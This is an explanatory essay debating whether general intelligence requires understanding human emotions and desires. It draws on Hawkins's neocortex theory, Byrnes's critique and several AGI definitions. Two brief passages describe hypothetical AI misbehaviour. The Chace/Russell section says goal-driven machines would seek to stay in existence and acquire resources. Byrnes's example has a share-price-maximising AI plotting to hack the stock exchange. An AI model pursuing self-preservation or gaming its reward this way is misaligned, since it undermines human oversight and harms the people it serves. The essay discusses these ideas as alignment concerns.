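# Does general intelligence require an understanding of human emotions and desires?

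## What the dispute is about

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many different kinds of task, including new ones. People have this ability, and they also spend much of their lives working out what others believe, want and feel. Neuroscientists, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about whether general intelligence depends on understanding others in this way. Those who think it doesn't often use the example of a robot on Mars. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019, Jeff Hawkins, the neuroscientist who founded the research company Numenta, asked why an intelligent system should have human-like emotions when it could be "just trying to build the space fort on Mars". In a second interview on the podcast in 2021, he said that if people want to live on Mars, intelligent machines will have to go first and build the habitat, with perhaps a thousand or ten thousand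 of them working as engineers.

Suppose that such a robot knows nothing of human feelings. It can still survey the ground, forecast dust storms, test a weld, ration its battery and find out why a drill keeps jamming. None of these tasks requires understanding anyone's state of mind, because nobody is there. But the habitat is for people who will arrive later, and the robot has no idea why they might want a window, or a door between the bunks and the kitchen. Designers on Earth can include both in the plans, but they can't plan for everything. If a supply capsule lands broken and the robot has to leave out one room, it can calculate which room saves the most material but can't tell which one the crew would miss. Is that a gap in its intelligence, or only in its instructions?

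Jeff Hawkins holds that a machine can be fully intelligent without human emotions or drives, a view he bases on his account of how the brain is built. He thinks that what a machine learns about depends on its job. A smart car has to know about driving and what matters in driving, but a machine for mathematics does not. Montana State University's *Chapter 8*, a set of course notes on his 2004 book *On Intelligence*, summarises him as saying that people can build intelligent machines, though not ones that act human or deal with us in human ways. The South China Morning Post's *In A Thousand Brains, Jeff Hawkins presents his theory of intelligence*, a review of his later book, gives his eventual aim as adaptable machines that can take on any task. This makes his claim bolder than it would be for a narrow device such as a pocket calculator, because "any task" would seem to include tasks that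 involve people.

The opposing view is that nothing would count as generally intelligent, or could become so, without understanding what people feel and want. Its proponents argue that people are a large part of the world an intelligent agent has to deal with, and that a learner gets most of its knowledge from people, through words and examples that make sense only to someone who can tell what the speaker meant. The view does not require the machine to feel anything itself. In the 2021 interview, Lex Fridman, who had studied pedestrians and cyclists, put a practical version to Hawkins, partly as devil's advocate. A pedestrian stepping into a Manhattan street glances at the car and then looks away, trusting the driver not to kill her. To get anywhere, the driver has to leave her slightly unsure of that. Fridman suggested that driving well seems to take a deep understanding of human nature.

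### Having emotions, understanding them, and caring

People who argue about this question tend to conflate having emotions, social understanding, and caring about what others want. Having emotions means being moved by states such as fear or affection. Social understanding is the ability to represent what people believe, want and feel, and to use that to predict what they will do. Caring about what others want means, here, only giving their wants some weight when deciding what to do.

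Having emotions, understanding other people's emotions and caring about their welfare can each occur without the others. A newborn baby has feelings, but it cannot work out what its mother is thinking and makes no effort to spare her trouble. A swindler understands his victim without caring about her. He can tell which widow is lonely, what she hopes to hear and how long she will trust him, and he uses this knowledge to empty her account. But he still has emotions of his own, such as greed and fear of the police. An example of understanding alone would be a program that reads a bank's correspondence and correctly predicts which customers are about to panic and withdraw their savings, but feels no panic itself and is not designed to give any weight to the customers' welfare.

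Caring without understanding is harder to picture. A delivery robot might have the single goal of getting every resident of a building whatever is on their list. The residents' wants then determine everything it does, although it has no emotions and could not explain why anyone orders a birthday cake or predict what the same person will want tomorrow. One could reasonably refuse to call this caring, but this thin sense of the word is still useful because it describes what the swindler lacks despite his knowledge.

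Much of the public argument about Hawkins concerns whether intelligent machines would have drives, which is a separate question from whether they must understand them. In *A new theory of intelligence*, a review of *A Thousand Brains*, Chace quotes the book's claim that intelligent machines will lack human-like emotions and drives "unless we purposely put them there", and does not find it very reassuring. The objection, which Chace credits to the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, is that a machine without goals would be rather pointless, while a machine with any goal will derive further goals from it, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. If the objection is right, the Mars robot would guard its power supply and stockpile spare parts without fearing death, but this would not settle whether it needed to know anything about people. Someone could also agree with Hawkins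 that an intelligent machine doesn't need emotions and still think it must understand them.

### Three senses of "requires"

The word "requires" is ambiguous too, and a good deal of the disagreement comes from this.

Social understanding might be *required by definition*, meaning that nothing without it would count as generally intelligent. A triathlon requires swimming in this sense. Someone who can't swim can't be a triathlete, but could still be a superb runner and cyclist. Similarly, a definition of general intelligence that includes social understanding would disqualify the Mars robot, but would not settle whether the robot could master geology, engineering and mathematics without it.

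Social understanding might be *required for learning*, meaning that nothing could become generally intelligent without acquiring it on the way. To avoid the triathlete's triviality, this claim must be about the other abilities, the running and cycling. Perhaps no learner can get from a handful of particular skills to general ones without first working out what a teacher is trying to show it. Even so, the finished intelligence might no longer need social understanding, just as a finished stone arch no longer needs the timber frame that held up its stones during construction. In that case, a robot that had needed social understanding in training could lose it on the flight to Mars and build just as well.

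Or social understanding might be *required for tasks*, meaning that some of the tasks a general intelligence must do are impossible without it. Bargaining with a supplier who may be bluffing is a plausible example. But an engineer who speaks no Portuguese cannot bargain in Lisbon without an interpreter, and nobody concludes that she lacks general intelligence or that she needed Portuguese to become an engineer. A task counts here only if any general intelligence must be able to do it, and people who define general intelligence differently disagree about which tasks those are.

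Taken alone, the Mars example is about what a task requires. It describes a large, difficult job in which, for long stretches, there is nobody to understand. Fridman's pedestrian example is also about a task, but one in which the machine has people to understand. Neither example explains how a machine could become intelligent enough to do either job. An opponent of Hawkins can accept that the robot has no use for social understanding on site and still insist that it could never have become a competent engineer without it.

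### Being able to learn about minds and already knowing about them

Hawkins accepts that intelligent machines could understand people. In response to the example of the pedestrian, he said that people learn the exchange of glances. They do it differently in different cities, so it cannot all be inborn, and an intelligent system could learn it too. Similarly, he said, he could study apes and learn something about their culture without being an ape, though perhaps not everything. For this purpose, he considered people "just part of the world". Elsewhere in the same conversation on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he imagined sending a machine across the universe that would represent him and understand our needs on Earth.

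The dispute therefore involves two questions, whether general intelligence requires the ability to learn about minds and whether it requires already knowing about them. A capable learner that has never met a person has the ability but not the knowledge. If the Mars robot is that kind of learner, it would be dangerous on its first day driving in Manhattan, but after some months of watching traffic it might drive as well as a local. Since general intelligence is an ability to learn, including in new situations, the robot's dangerous driving on the first day is no evidence that it lacks general intelligence, though a failure to improve would be.

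The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hawkins can accept that a general intelligence must be *able* to learn about people, given the chance, and deny only that it must already have done so. His opponents can agree, unless they think a system needs that knowledge to become a general learner in the first place. They would then disagree with Hawkins about whether general intelligence requires the knowledge in the learning sense of "requires".

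A less obvious disagreement is about whether people can be modelled in the same way as everything else. Hawkins treats them as one more thing to model, but someone else might say that beliefs and feelings are too well hidden for that. A learner can pick up a coffee cup and turn it round, but it never sees a belief, only the behaviour that results, and perhaps it needs some special equipment to infer the belief from the behaviour. A person born deaf can be brilliant at almost anything and still be unable to hear that a note is flat. If minds are like musical pitch, a machine could be excellent at learning nearly everything else and remain bad at understanding people however long it watched them. Whether such a machine would still be *generally* intelligent depends partly on how the term is defined.

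### How psychologists test for it

In psychology, theory of mind means attributing beliefs, desires and other mental states to others. It is the part of social understanding that psychologists have tested most, usually with the false-belief test.

In the best-known version, a child watches a short scene with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. A child who says "the box" has given the marble's real location, as if Sally knew whatever the child knows. Experimenters usually also ask where the marble is now and where it was at the beginning, to distinguish a child who misjudges Sally from one who has lost track of the story.

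The test works only if Sally's belief is false. Had Anne left the marble alone, a child who thinks about Sally and a child who thinks only about marbles would both correctly answer "the basket". Once Anne moves it, only the first child gets the answer right. Suppose a robot has a world model, an internal representation that predicts how its environment will respond to actions, but the model covers only physical objects. The robot could track the marble perfectly and still predict that Sally will look in the box. To pass, it needs a separate record of where Sally thinks the marble is, which stays the same while she is out of the room, and it needs to predict her actions from that record.

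The test is narrow. It concerns belief, since the story presents Sally as wanting her marble, and it does not cover grief, embarrassment or spite. A child or a machine might also reach the right answer without thinking about Sally's mind, by using the rule of thumb that people look for things where they last put them, so researchers vary the story. A single sitting measures what somebody already knows about minds. Finding out whether they can learn would require teaching them and testing them again.

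### What different kinds of evidence can show

If general intelligence requires an understanding of human emotions and desires, nothing can be generally intelligent without it. Examples that fit this claim can't prove it, however many there are, because a single clear exception would refute it. Humans, the most familiar examples, are also of limited help because they grow up among other people, which makes it hard to separate what made them intelligent from what made them social.

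A definition of general intelligence can settle whether it requires an understanding of human emotions and desires by definition, but only for people who accept that definition. Mathematical proofs can go further and show that any agent that does well at a certain kind of task must carry certain information about its surroundings. If those surroundings include people, that information may amount to social understanding, though a proof applies only where its assumptions hold.

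Studies of people look for a dissociation, a case in which one ability is impaired or absent while another is intact. An adult who reasons well after a brain injury has damaged their understanding of other minds would show that a mature brain can reason well with that understanding impaired. The case would reveal very little about whether learning requires such understanding, since the adult learned most of what they know before the injury. A condition present from early childhood is better evidence about learning, provided that the social ability is really missing and not just slow to develop or unusual. Comparisons between animal species can suggest how intelligence arose, for instance whether living in groups drove it. But evolution may have taken one of several possible routes, so even a firm answer would not establish what a machine needs.

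Machines allow experiments that nobody could carry out on a child. Researchers can disable part of a trained system and see which abilities fail, a procedure known as ablation. This shows what that system depends on, but another system might do the same work differently. Many of the systems they study are language models, which are trained to predict text that people wrote, so their training includes information about people from the start. An engineer can also train a machine on data that excludes people. If that machine became generally intelligent, it would refute the learning claim. If it stayed narrow, the missing data would be only one of several possible causes. Machines already working on building sites and roads provide more modest evidence about which jobs a system can do today with little or no knowledge of people, and when someone has to step in.

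## Hawkins's argument from how the brain is built

Jeff Hawkins argues from the brain's anatomy that machines could be intelligent without having human emotions. He thinks one part of the brain makes people intelligent and other parts make them afraid, hungry or fond of each other, so engineers could copy the first part and leave out the rest. He has made this argument in two books, *On Intelligence* (2004) and *A Thousand Brains* (2021), and in several interviews.

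1. Intelligence is the ability to learn a model of the world.
2. In people, the neocortex learns this model. The neocortex is the folded sheet that wraps around the rest of the brain, and it consists of one circuit, repeated many times over, which learns through movement.
3. Drives and emotions come from the rest of the brain, which Hawkins calls the old brain.
4. A model of the world has no wishes of its own, any more than a map does.
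5. Engineers can therefore copy the neocortex without the old brain, and choose for themselves which goals to give the machine.

If the argument works, a machine can be intelligent without *having* human emotions. Concluding that it could also be intelligent without *understanding* them takes an extra premise, because none of the five steps is about understanding.

### A model of the world

Hawkins's definition of intelligence replaces an older one from the mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed judging a machine by whether people exchanging written messages with it could tell it from a human being. A machine could hardly pass this test without knowing what people feel and want, so anyone who accepts it has more or less accepted the view of Hawkins's opponents that intelligence requires social understanding. *Review of "On Intelligence"* (2005) quotes Hawkins's complaint that, on Turing's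 approach, an artificial system "just has to produce humanlike behavior". On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019, he called human-level intelligence "a false goal" and said that dogs are intelligent too. By analogy, he said, a cheap one-chip computer is still a computer because it works on the same principles as a big server.

In his second interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in 2021, Hawkins defined intelligence as "the ability to learn a model of the world". The model covers what things look and feel like, where they are relative to each other and how they behave. He had never picked up the water bottle in front of him, but he expected the cap to turn when he twisted it, with a small noise as the plastic came apart. If the bottle had felt hot, he would have been surprised and learned where his model was wrong. On this account, a learner makes predictions all the time, mostly without noticing,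 and improves by correcting the ones that fail.

Hawkins's definition doesn't require the model to include any particular subject. He said that he and Fridman could know about quite different things and both be very smart, so a robot that had learned about rock, metal and weather, but nothing about people, could presumably qualify. But he also said that the model represents "the structure of everything", so an opponent could accept his definition and still object that a model without people leaves out a large part of the world. Hawkins probably means an ability to learn about anything, since nobody has a finished model of everything.

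### One circuit for every subject

The neocortex makes up about 70 to 75 per cent of the human brain by volume, and Hawkins stresses how little it varies across regions. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle argued that every region works on the same principle, and that a region handles sight or sound only because it receives signals from the eyes or the ears. Hawkins offers several kinds of evidence for this. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that if experimenters redirect a developing animal's optic nerve to a different region, that region becomes visual. In people born blind, the region that would have handled sight takes on other work. In *A Thousand Brains* he added that the human neocortex expanded within a few million years, which he considers too short a time for evolution to produce several complex new abilities but long enough for it to make more copies of one. He also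 points out that people can program computers and make ice cream, though humans did not evolve to do either.

The repeated unit is the cortical column, which is about the size of a grain of rice. Hawkins estimates that a human brain has about 150,000 of them. Each column receives signals from only a small patch of skin or retina. Suppose that one column receives signals from a fingertip moving over a coffee cup. To learn the cup's shape, the column has to track both where the fingertip is on the cup and what it feels there. It tracks location using what Hawkins calls a reference frame, which works like a map grid that is fixed to the cup and moves with it. The column builds a model of the cup by storing what the finger felt at each location. It uses the model to predict what the finger will feel at the next location, and adjusts the model when the prediction is wrong. Thousands of other columns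 build their own models of the cup at the same time, and the columns settle on what the object is by a kind of vote.

The movement need not be physical. In 2019 Hawkins said that a mathematical AI might move through mathematical spaces, and that an AI on the internet might move by following links.

Hawkins claims that the circuit is the same whatever the subject. In 2021, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he applied this claim to people. He said that his memories of people have no special place in his brain, and that his research group would not look for special circuits for understanding other humans. If he is right, a machine with a copy of the circuit would need only experience to learn about minds.

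Hawkins calls the evidence for a common circuit overwhelming, but in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 281*, an interview with Hawkins and his colleague Viviane Clay, Rutt suggested that most neuroscientists would accept a weaker version of the idea. Hawkins also allows for exceptions. He told Rutt that primates have extra machinery in the part of the neocortex that handles vision, and he told Fridman that language is "sort of built into our brains". If evolution has adjusted the common circuit for sight and speech, it could also have adjusted it for dealing with other people, and a machine with only the standard version would lack that adjustment. The machine might still learn about minds, just as dogs and rats can see even though, as Hawkins pointed out, they don't have the primates' extra machinery.

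### What the old brain adds

Hawkins assigns drives and emotions to the old brain, along with breathing, heart rate and basic behaviours such as walking. In *A Thousand Brains* he illustrates the division with an imaginary conversation between the old brain and the neocortex. The old brain says it is hungry. The neocortex replies that it knows of two places with food, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live. The neocortex mentions the tigers calmly, but the old brain associates them with danger and, on hearing the word, releases chemicals that amount to an order to drop that plan.

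In this account, the neocortex is like a map, which shows the way to both the river and the tigers but gives no reason to choose one over the other. Hawkins infers that a machine with only an artificial neocortex would have no preferences, even about its own survival. Chace quotes him as having "no concerns about unplugging a conscious machine". In the 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he imagined such a machine "in a trance thinking about mathematics" or working on the space fort on Mars, and he advised builders, "Just stick to the neocortex".

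Hawkins accepts that a map of the world doesn't supply goals, and that they have to come from somewhere. In *A Thousand Brains* he wrote that a team of building robots would be useless if they reached Mars and spent the day "lying around in the sunlight". In the 2021 interview he said that an intelligent system needs some kind of body, physical or virtual, as well as goals and some idea of what is dangerous, and that its designers have to supply them. His car, for instance, follows his directions until it detects that he is about to hit something, and then it brakes. He thinks a useful machine needs motives, but that it would not acquire human ones unless somebody built them in.

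He described the Martian robots in more detail on The Jim Rutt Show. They could not keep going back to Earth for more data, so they would have to solve problems by looking around and experimenting. A robot that needed a screwdriver but had none would look for something with a similar part, perhaps a nail clipper, and try that. This method comes from his account of learning. The robot compares one part of an unfamiliar object with parts of objects it knows and guesses that similar parts behave in similar ways.

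Hawkins added that he would assume an unfamiliar panel was a light switch if it was where light switches usually are. People put switches beside doors because they dislike crossing a dark room, but a robot could learn the pattern without knowing the reason. It would have trouble only when it had to depart from the pattern, for instance in a Martian room unlike any on Earth.

### From having emotions to understanding them

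So far the argument concerns only the machine's own emotions. The conclusion that the Martian robots needn't understand human emotions either also depends on Hawkins's remark that what a machine models depends on its job. A robot alone on Mars would have to know about construction, but perhaps not about human psychology. This is an inference from his view, however, and in his interviews he has put more emphasis on machines' ability to learn about people.

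Hawkins's own organisation, the non-profit Thousand Brains Project, intends its machines to learn about minds. He founded it to turn his theory into technology, and its *Capabilities of the System* says that its system should be able to solve any task the neocortex can solve. The developers list modelling other entities, which they label "Theory of Mind", among the abilities the system should eventually have, along with language and abstract concepts. They expect all of these to come from the same principles as its ability to recognise objects, though Monty, which *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) presents as the first system of this kind, does not have them yet. A machine that could never learn about minds would fail the project's standard, because people's brains evidently can, though a particular robot might never learn anything about them in its working life.

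Fridman's example of the pedestrian in Manhattan tests Hawkins's view on a task that involves many people. Hawkins replied that people learn the customs involved, which vary from city to city, but Fridman suspected that people also draw on things they were born with.

The variation shows that people learn the details, but not that they learn them without any inborn preparation. Languages vary from place to place too, yet Hawkins thinks people are born with some preparation for language. A child might likewise be born ready to notice a glance, and then learn what it means in Naples or Oslo. To find out how well a machine can drive without that preparation, we have to look at the record of driverless cars, because an argument about the neocortex can't settle it.

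In this argument, Hawkins also says little about where a machine would get its knowledge. A person can learn the shape of a coffee cup by running a finger over it, but most of what an engineer knows came from other people. Hawkins himself said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2021 that one person can learn some physics and teach it to another, and that people together can do things that none of them could do alone. But he treats how someone came to know a thing as a separate question from what it is for a brain to know it, and he studies the second.

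Clay, who directs the Thousand Brains Project, gave an example on The Jim Rutt Show that shows why the separation might matter. Her one-year-old son watches her do something once and then does it himself. She offered this as evidence that children learn far more quickly than deep neural networks, the layered learning systems behind most present-day AI. But the boy is also learning from a person. If she scratches her nose while opening a jar, he has to work out that the scratching is not part of opening jars. Someone who thinks learning requires social understanding would say that he does this by grasping what his mother is trying to do. Hawkins could answer that the boy only has to notice which movements make the lid come off. The five steps are compatible with both explanations.

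### Byrnes's Judge

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who credits Hawkins with first interesting him in neuroscience as a route to general intelligence, agrees that goals are separate from intelligence. But he objects that Hawkins makes adding them sound easy. Byrnes starts from the conversation about the tigers. The artificial neocortex proposes plans, and another component, which he calls the Judge, scores them as good or bad. He asks what engineers would have to put inside the Judge to make a robot want to build a Mars colony.

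The Judge can't be an intelligent machine that understands the world, because then it would need goals of its own, and something else would have to supply those. Byrnes therefore supposes that it is a fairly simple program. But a simple program has no concept of a lubricant, which becomes a problem as soon as the robot has to plan ahead. The colony needs a machine to make oxygen, the machine needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant, but there isn't any. As the robot thinks of ways to get some, the Judge has to score the promising ideas above the useless ones without understanding any of them.

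Byrnes answers that the Judge could work backwards from the goal. Suppose it already gives a high score to the pattern of activity that represents the colony in the artificial neocortex. When the neocortex proposes a plan in which an oxygen machine helps make the colony possible, the Judge records that the pattern for "oxygen machine" is probably good too. The gear then gets its score from the oxygen machine, and the lubricant from the gear. Byrnes believes the human brain has exactly this kind of mechanism.

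But all the later scores depend on the first one, and Byrnes says he doesn't know how anyone would set it. Engineers can probably write only a crude version of what they want into a simple program. His example is a machine that runs a company and has a Judge that favours only a higher share price. For a year or two it makes good business decisions while it works out how to hack into the stock exchange and set the price to infinity. Even a well-chosen goal might not survive, because the scores the Judge has recorded can drift from those it would give if it saw the results. Byrnes notes that Hawkins explains in *A Thousand Brains* how the neocortex can thwart the old brain, and approves of its doing so, but doesn't expect the same trouble from robots.

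This is a serious difficulty for anyone building the robot, but it concerns the robot's motivation. It would arise even if nobody meant to live on Mars, and engineers couldn't solve it by teaching the artificial neocortex about human feelings. The robot might correctly predict which room the crew would miss and still leave that room out because the Judge had given it a low score. Byrnes describes a similar puzzle in people. On Hawkins's account, a man's desire to be popular comes from his old brain, but only his neocortex can work out whether he is. Byrnes thinks nobody has properly explained how the two work together.

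If designers choose certain goals for a robot, it will need social understanding to pursue them, whether or not it needs any to be intelligent. Byrnes mentions one such goal that sounds attractive, which is always to try to do what the programmer wants. To do more than follow written orders, the robot would need some idea of what that is.

Byrnes also doubts that an artificial neocortex with no motives at all could be very intelligent, which is a basic objection to the comparison with a map. Hawkins's circuit learns by correcting failed predictions, but some predictions come true because the predictor acts on them. If a system predicts that it will raise its arm and then raises it, the prediction hasn't failed. The same is true when it predicts what it will think about next. So failed predictions can't teach it which line of thought is worth pursuing, when to break a problem into parts, or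 when to give up. Byrnes thinks that people learn these things through reward, though he allows that a machine might learn them another way.

If Byrnes is right, Hawkins's mathematician in a trance would have to find some lines of thought more rewarding than others. But the reward could be for shorter proofs, and Byrnes's reasoning doesn't require fear or affection. Whether people can decide well without emotion is a separate question, and patients with brain injuries are better evidence on it.

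### Does the brain divide where Hawkins says it does?

Neuroscientists are likely to object most to the split between the old brain and the neocortex. Hawkins says that only mammals have a neocortex, and he treats it as a late addition to a much older organ. Byrnes, though sympathetic, expects this to infuriate neuroscientists, and refers readers to a paper called *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*. Birds and reptiles have a closely related structure, the pallium. When the researcher Tegan McCaslin compared the bird pallium with the primate neocortex, she found no obvious difference in intelligence for the same number of neurons. The cerebellum and the thalamus, which Hawkins counts as old, also expanded greatly in humans relative to chimpanzees. The neocortex doesn't produce language or music by itself, since the thalamus, basal ganglia, cerebellum and hippocampus all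 contribute.

The evolutionary objections do little to weaken Hawkins's argument about machines. He needs it to be possible to build the part that learns without the part that supplies human drives, and which part is older doesn't affect that. The fact that the parts work together is a bigger problem for him, because "just stick to the neocortex" is bad advice if the neocortex can't do its job alone.

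Byrnes proposes to fix this by drawing the line elsewhere. On one side he puts the parts that start out knowing nothing and learn during a person's life, which he says are the neocortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala, and parts of the basal ganglia, thalamus and cerebellum. On the other he puts parts such as the hypothalamus and the brainstem, which push people from birth towards things like winning allies and away from things like falling off cliffs. With the line there, he considers Hawkins "correct in spirit".

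Byrnes's division of the brain would have a builder copy more than Hawkins's would. Hawkins said on The Jim Rutt Show that his team is not emulating the amygdala, which he associated with the fight-or-flight reaction, and doesn't want to. Byrnes counts the amygdala among the parts that learn. He also thinks wanting is partly learned. When someone wants to get out of debt, he says, the neocortex stores what "getting out of debt" means and the basal ganglia store the fact that she wants it. An engineer who copied everything on Byrnes's list would therefore copy some of the machinery of wanting, but could still leave out the inborn drives that make people dread a cliff edge or enjoy company. That leaves out less than omitting the whole old brain, but it may be enough to support Hawkins's conclusion, because without those drives the machine would have no particular reason to want what people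 want.

Social understanding seems to depend on the parts of the brain that learn, wherever one divides them from the old brain. When people in a brain scanner work out what a character in a story believes, as in the Sally-Anne test, activity rises in several regions, including the temporoparietal junction, above and behind the ear, and the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead. Both are in the neocortex. This fits Hawkins's view that people are one more thing for the neocortex to model, and it suggests that a machine with a copied neocortex could learn about minds if it had people to observe. It also means that leaving out the old brain would not by itself remove the ability to understand people.

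However, a scan can't show how a region acquired its skill, and the old brain may have helped. Hawkins said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2021 that parts of the brain outside the neocortex are very much involved in social interaction and emotion. One of Byrnes's readers suggested that the old brain might have crude detectors for events such as a smile, a glare or a shout, and that the neocortex builds on these until it can represent something as complicated as a rival. Byrnes replied that he thought much the same. A baby with such detectors would have a reason to attend to faces from the start. An artificial neocortex without them might treat a face like a coffee cup, as one more object with a shape to learn. On Hawkins's theory, it could still learn to understand people, but engineers might have to direct its attention to them, and it might need far more examples than a child does.

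## Whether definitions of general intelligence include social understanding

Most written definitions of general intelligence come from AI researchers, who call a machine that has it an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. They disagree about what would qualify. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects a range of definitions. One requires flexibility and reliability comparable to a human's, while another requires an AI to be better than the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

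We can compare the definitions by applying them to a hypothetical machine that surpasses the best engineers and mathematicians but cannot tell what anyone believes, wants or feels, and could never learn to. It could design a bridge but would not understand why the families whose houses are in the way are upset. Whether this machine counts as generally intelligent depends on the definition, and sometimes on how strictly one reads it.

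### Conversation and paid work

The bridge-builder would fail Turing's test of passing for a human in written conversation. A judge would only have to ask it what to write to a friend whose mother has just died. But passing the test proves little. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) points out that in practice the test often shows how easy people are to fool, and that language models already pass some versions of it.

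Morris and colleagues conclude that a definition of AGI should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. They infer that an AGI needn't be sentient, so their definition doesn't require it to have emotions. The definition still covers understanding people's emotions, because that is something a system can do.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition doesn't mention social ability, so whether the bridge-builder qualifies depends on how much valuable work requires it. "Most" presumably means more than half, but it is unclear whether to count whole jobs or individual tasks. A hospital, for example, pays a nurse both to set up a drip and to talk a frightened patient into accepting it. The bridge-builder can do only the first, so it fails at nursing as a whole job. If tasks are counted separately,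 it gets credit for the drip, and might pass the halfway mark with all the other technical tasks in the economy, such as making spreadsheets and circuit diagrams. The requirement to be "highly autonomous" counts against it, though, because it would often need a human colleague to do the talking.

Morris and colleagues raise a different objection to the charter. Some abilities we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no clear economic value. They allow that emotional intelligence might show up indirectly, for instance in a successful chief executive. Under the economic definition, social understanding matters only where somebody pays for it, so settling a family quarrel at a funeral would not count.

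Other definitions in their review seem to require social ability without naming it. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel described AGI as a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. People can typically tell when they have offended a friend, so on a strict reading the bridge-builder doesn't meet this definition. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tasks for judging success: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a long program without bugs, and translating mathematical proofs into symbols. The bridge-builder would do well on the program and the proofs. But it could recite every event in Jane Austen's *Emma* without noticing that Emma is wrong about whom Mr Elton hopes to marry.

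### Lists of abilities and their weights

Researchers can avoid some of this vagueness by listing the abilities that make up general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. It scores systems out of 100, with ten points for each of ten broad abilities, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing. Theory of mind is worth two points, as part of on-the-spot reasoning. In the sample question, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The chips inside are mouldy, and the system has to work out whether she is likely to know that. To earn the two points, it must also reach human level on two published sets of theory-of-mind questions, 87.5 per cent on one and 85.4 per cent on the other.

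The bridge-builder would lose those two points. It would probably lose two more on common sense, which includes knowing what makes people angry, and a few on recognising facial expressions, following films and picking out the angriest of several voices. It could still get full marks for social science without knowing any psychology, because a system only has to be proficient in two of five subjects, such as microeconomics and geography.

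All this might leave the bridge-builder with a score above 90. Hendrycks and colleagues count only a score of 100 as AGI, so it would fall just short. In 2025 they gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 57, with both points for theory of mind and none for storing long-term memories.

The low weight partly reflects where the list came from. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted it from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of mental test results. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces sixteen broad abilities from one account of the theory. The sixteen include smell, touch and speed of movement, but not understanding people. Hendrycks and colleagues match deduction and induction to particular abilities in the theory, but they don't do this for theory of mind. This absence is only weak evidence that social understanding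 isn't part of intelligence, because a list drawn from test results can contain only abilities that somebody tested.

Critics object more to how the scores are combined than to the list of abilities. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that an average lets exceptional performance in one area hide a complete lack of ability in another. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system that retains nothing new between sessions could be called generally intelligent, even if it is very fast. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves make a similar point about memory, and recommend publishing a system's full profile as well as its total score.

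One possible remedy is to multiply the ten scores together and take the tenth root, so that a zero on any broad ability makes the total zero. If the bridge-builder loses only the two points for theory of mind, its reasoning score falls from 100 per cent to 80. The tenth root of 0.8 is about 0.98, so its total would still be 98 out of 100. The penalty is small because theory of mind is a small part of one ability. If social understanding were one of the ten, the same formula would give the bridge-builder a total of zero.

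Google DeepMind's newer list does include social understanding. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) name "social cognition" as one of ten faculties, alongside others such as perception, memory and reasoning. They divide it into theory of mind, reading social cues such as tone of voice, and social skills, including cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception. They propose comparing a system on each faculty with a broad sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, without weighting the faculties or calculating a total. They write that a system that lags behind people on even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. By that standard, the bridge-builder would fail however well it did on the other nine.

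Burnell and colleagues present the list as a hypothesis and think some aspects of human cognition may well prove irrelevant to machines. They also say that good tests of social cognition are scarce. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI* and, at the same time, launched a public competition to build the tests it needs.

Burnell and colleagues describe eight basic faculties, and social cognition as what happens when a system applies several of them together in dealing with others. This fits Hawkins's view that people are one more thing to model. A machine with all eight faculties would presumably become good at understanding people if it spent enough time among them. The bridge-builder's permanent inability to learn about people would mean either that it lacked one of the eight, and so had some wider weakness, or that understanding people takes something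 the eight leave out.

The earlier DeepMind framework is less definite. Morris and colleagues want any future test of AGI to cover social intelligence and theory of mind, but they don't propose a test or any weights. They rank systems by level, and a "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on *most* cognitive tasks. The bridge-builder might manage that. But they also write that, to show a system is not an AGI at some level, it is enough to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. By that rule, failing questions like the one about Mary and the Pringles would disqualify the bridge-builder.

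They expect the eventual pass mark to be very high but below 100 per cent, since individual people also have uneven abilities and we still consider them generally intelligent. They leave open whether some tasks should be compulsory. Their clearest reason for caring about social ability is that an AI may work well as a collaborator or an independent agent only if it is good at things like theory of mind and knowing when to ask for help. That would make social understanding necessary for certain tasks without making it part of what "intelligence" means.

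### Chollet's measure of learning

The AI researcher François Chollet defines general intelligence by how a system learns. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) summarises his 2019 proposal as defining an AGI as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve new problems for which nobody designed or trained it. A system might be good at this even if it knows almost nothing, and a huge store of knowledge does not guarantee the ability. Under this definition, a lack of experience with people would not count against a system.

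Since no learner starts from nothing, Chollet also specifies what a learner may know at the outset. He allows only "core knowledge", the concepts that children everywhere typically acquire before the age of four. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) lists his choices as objects, numbers, basic geometry and goal-directedness, which supports reasoning about agents and their intentions. The psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler, whose work he drew on, described four core systems and considered adding a fifth for social cognition. Chollet therefore leaves out language and custom but includes some understanding of other minds.

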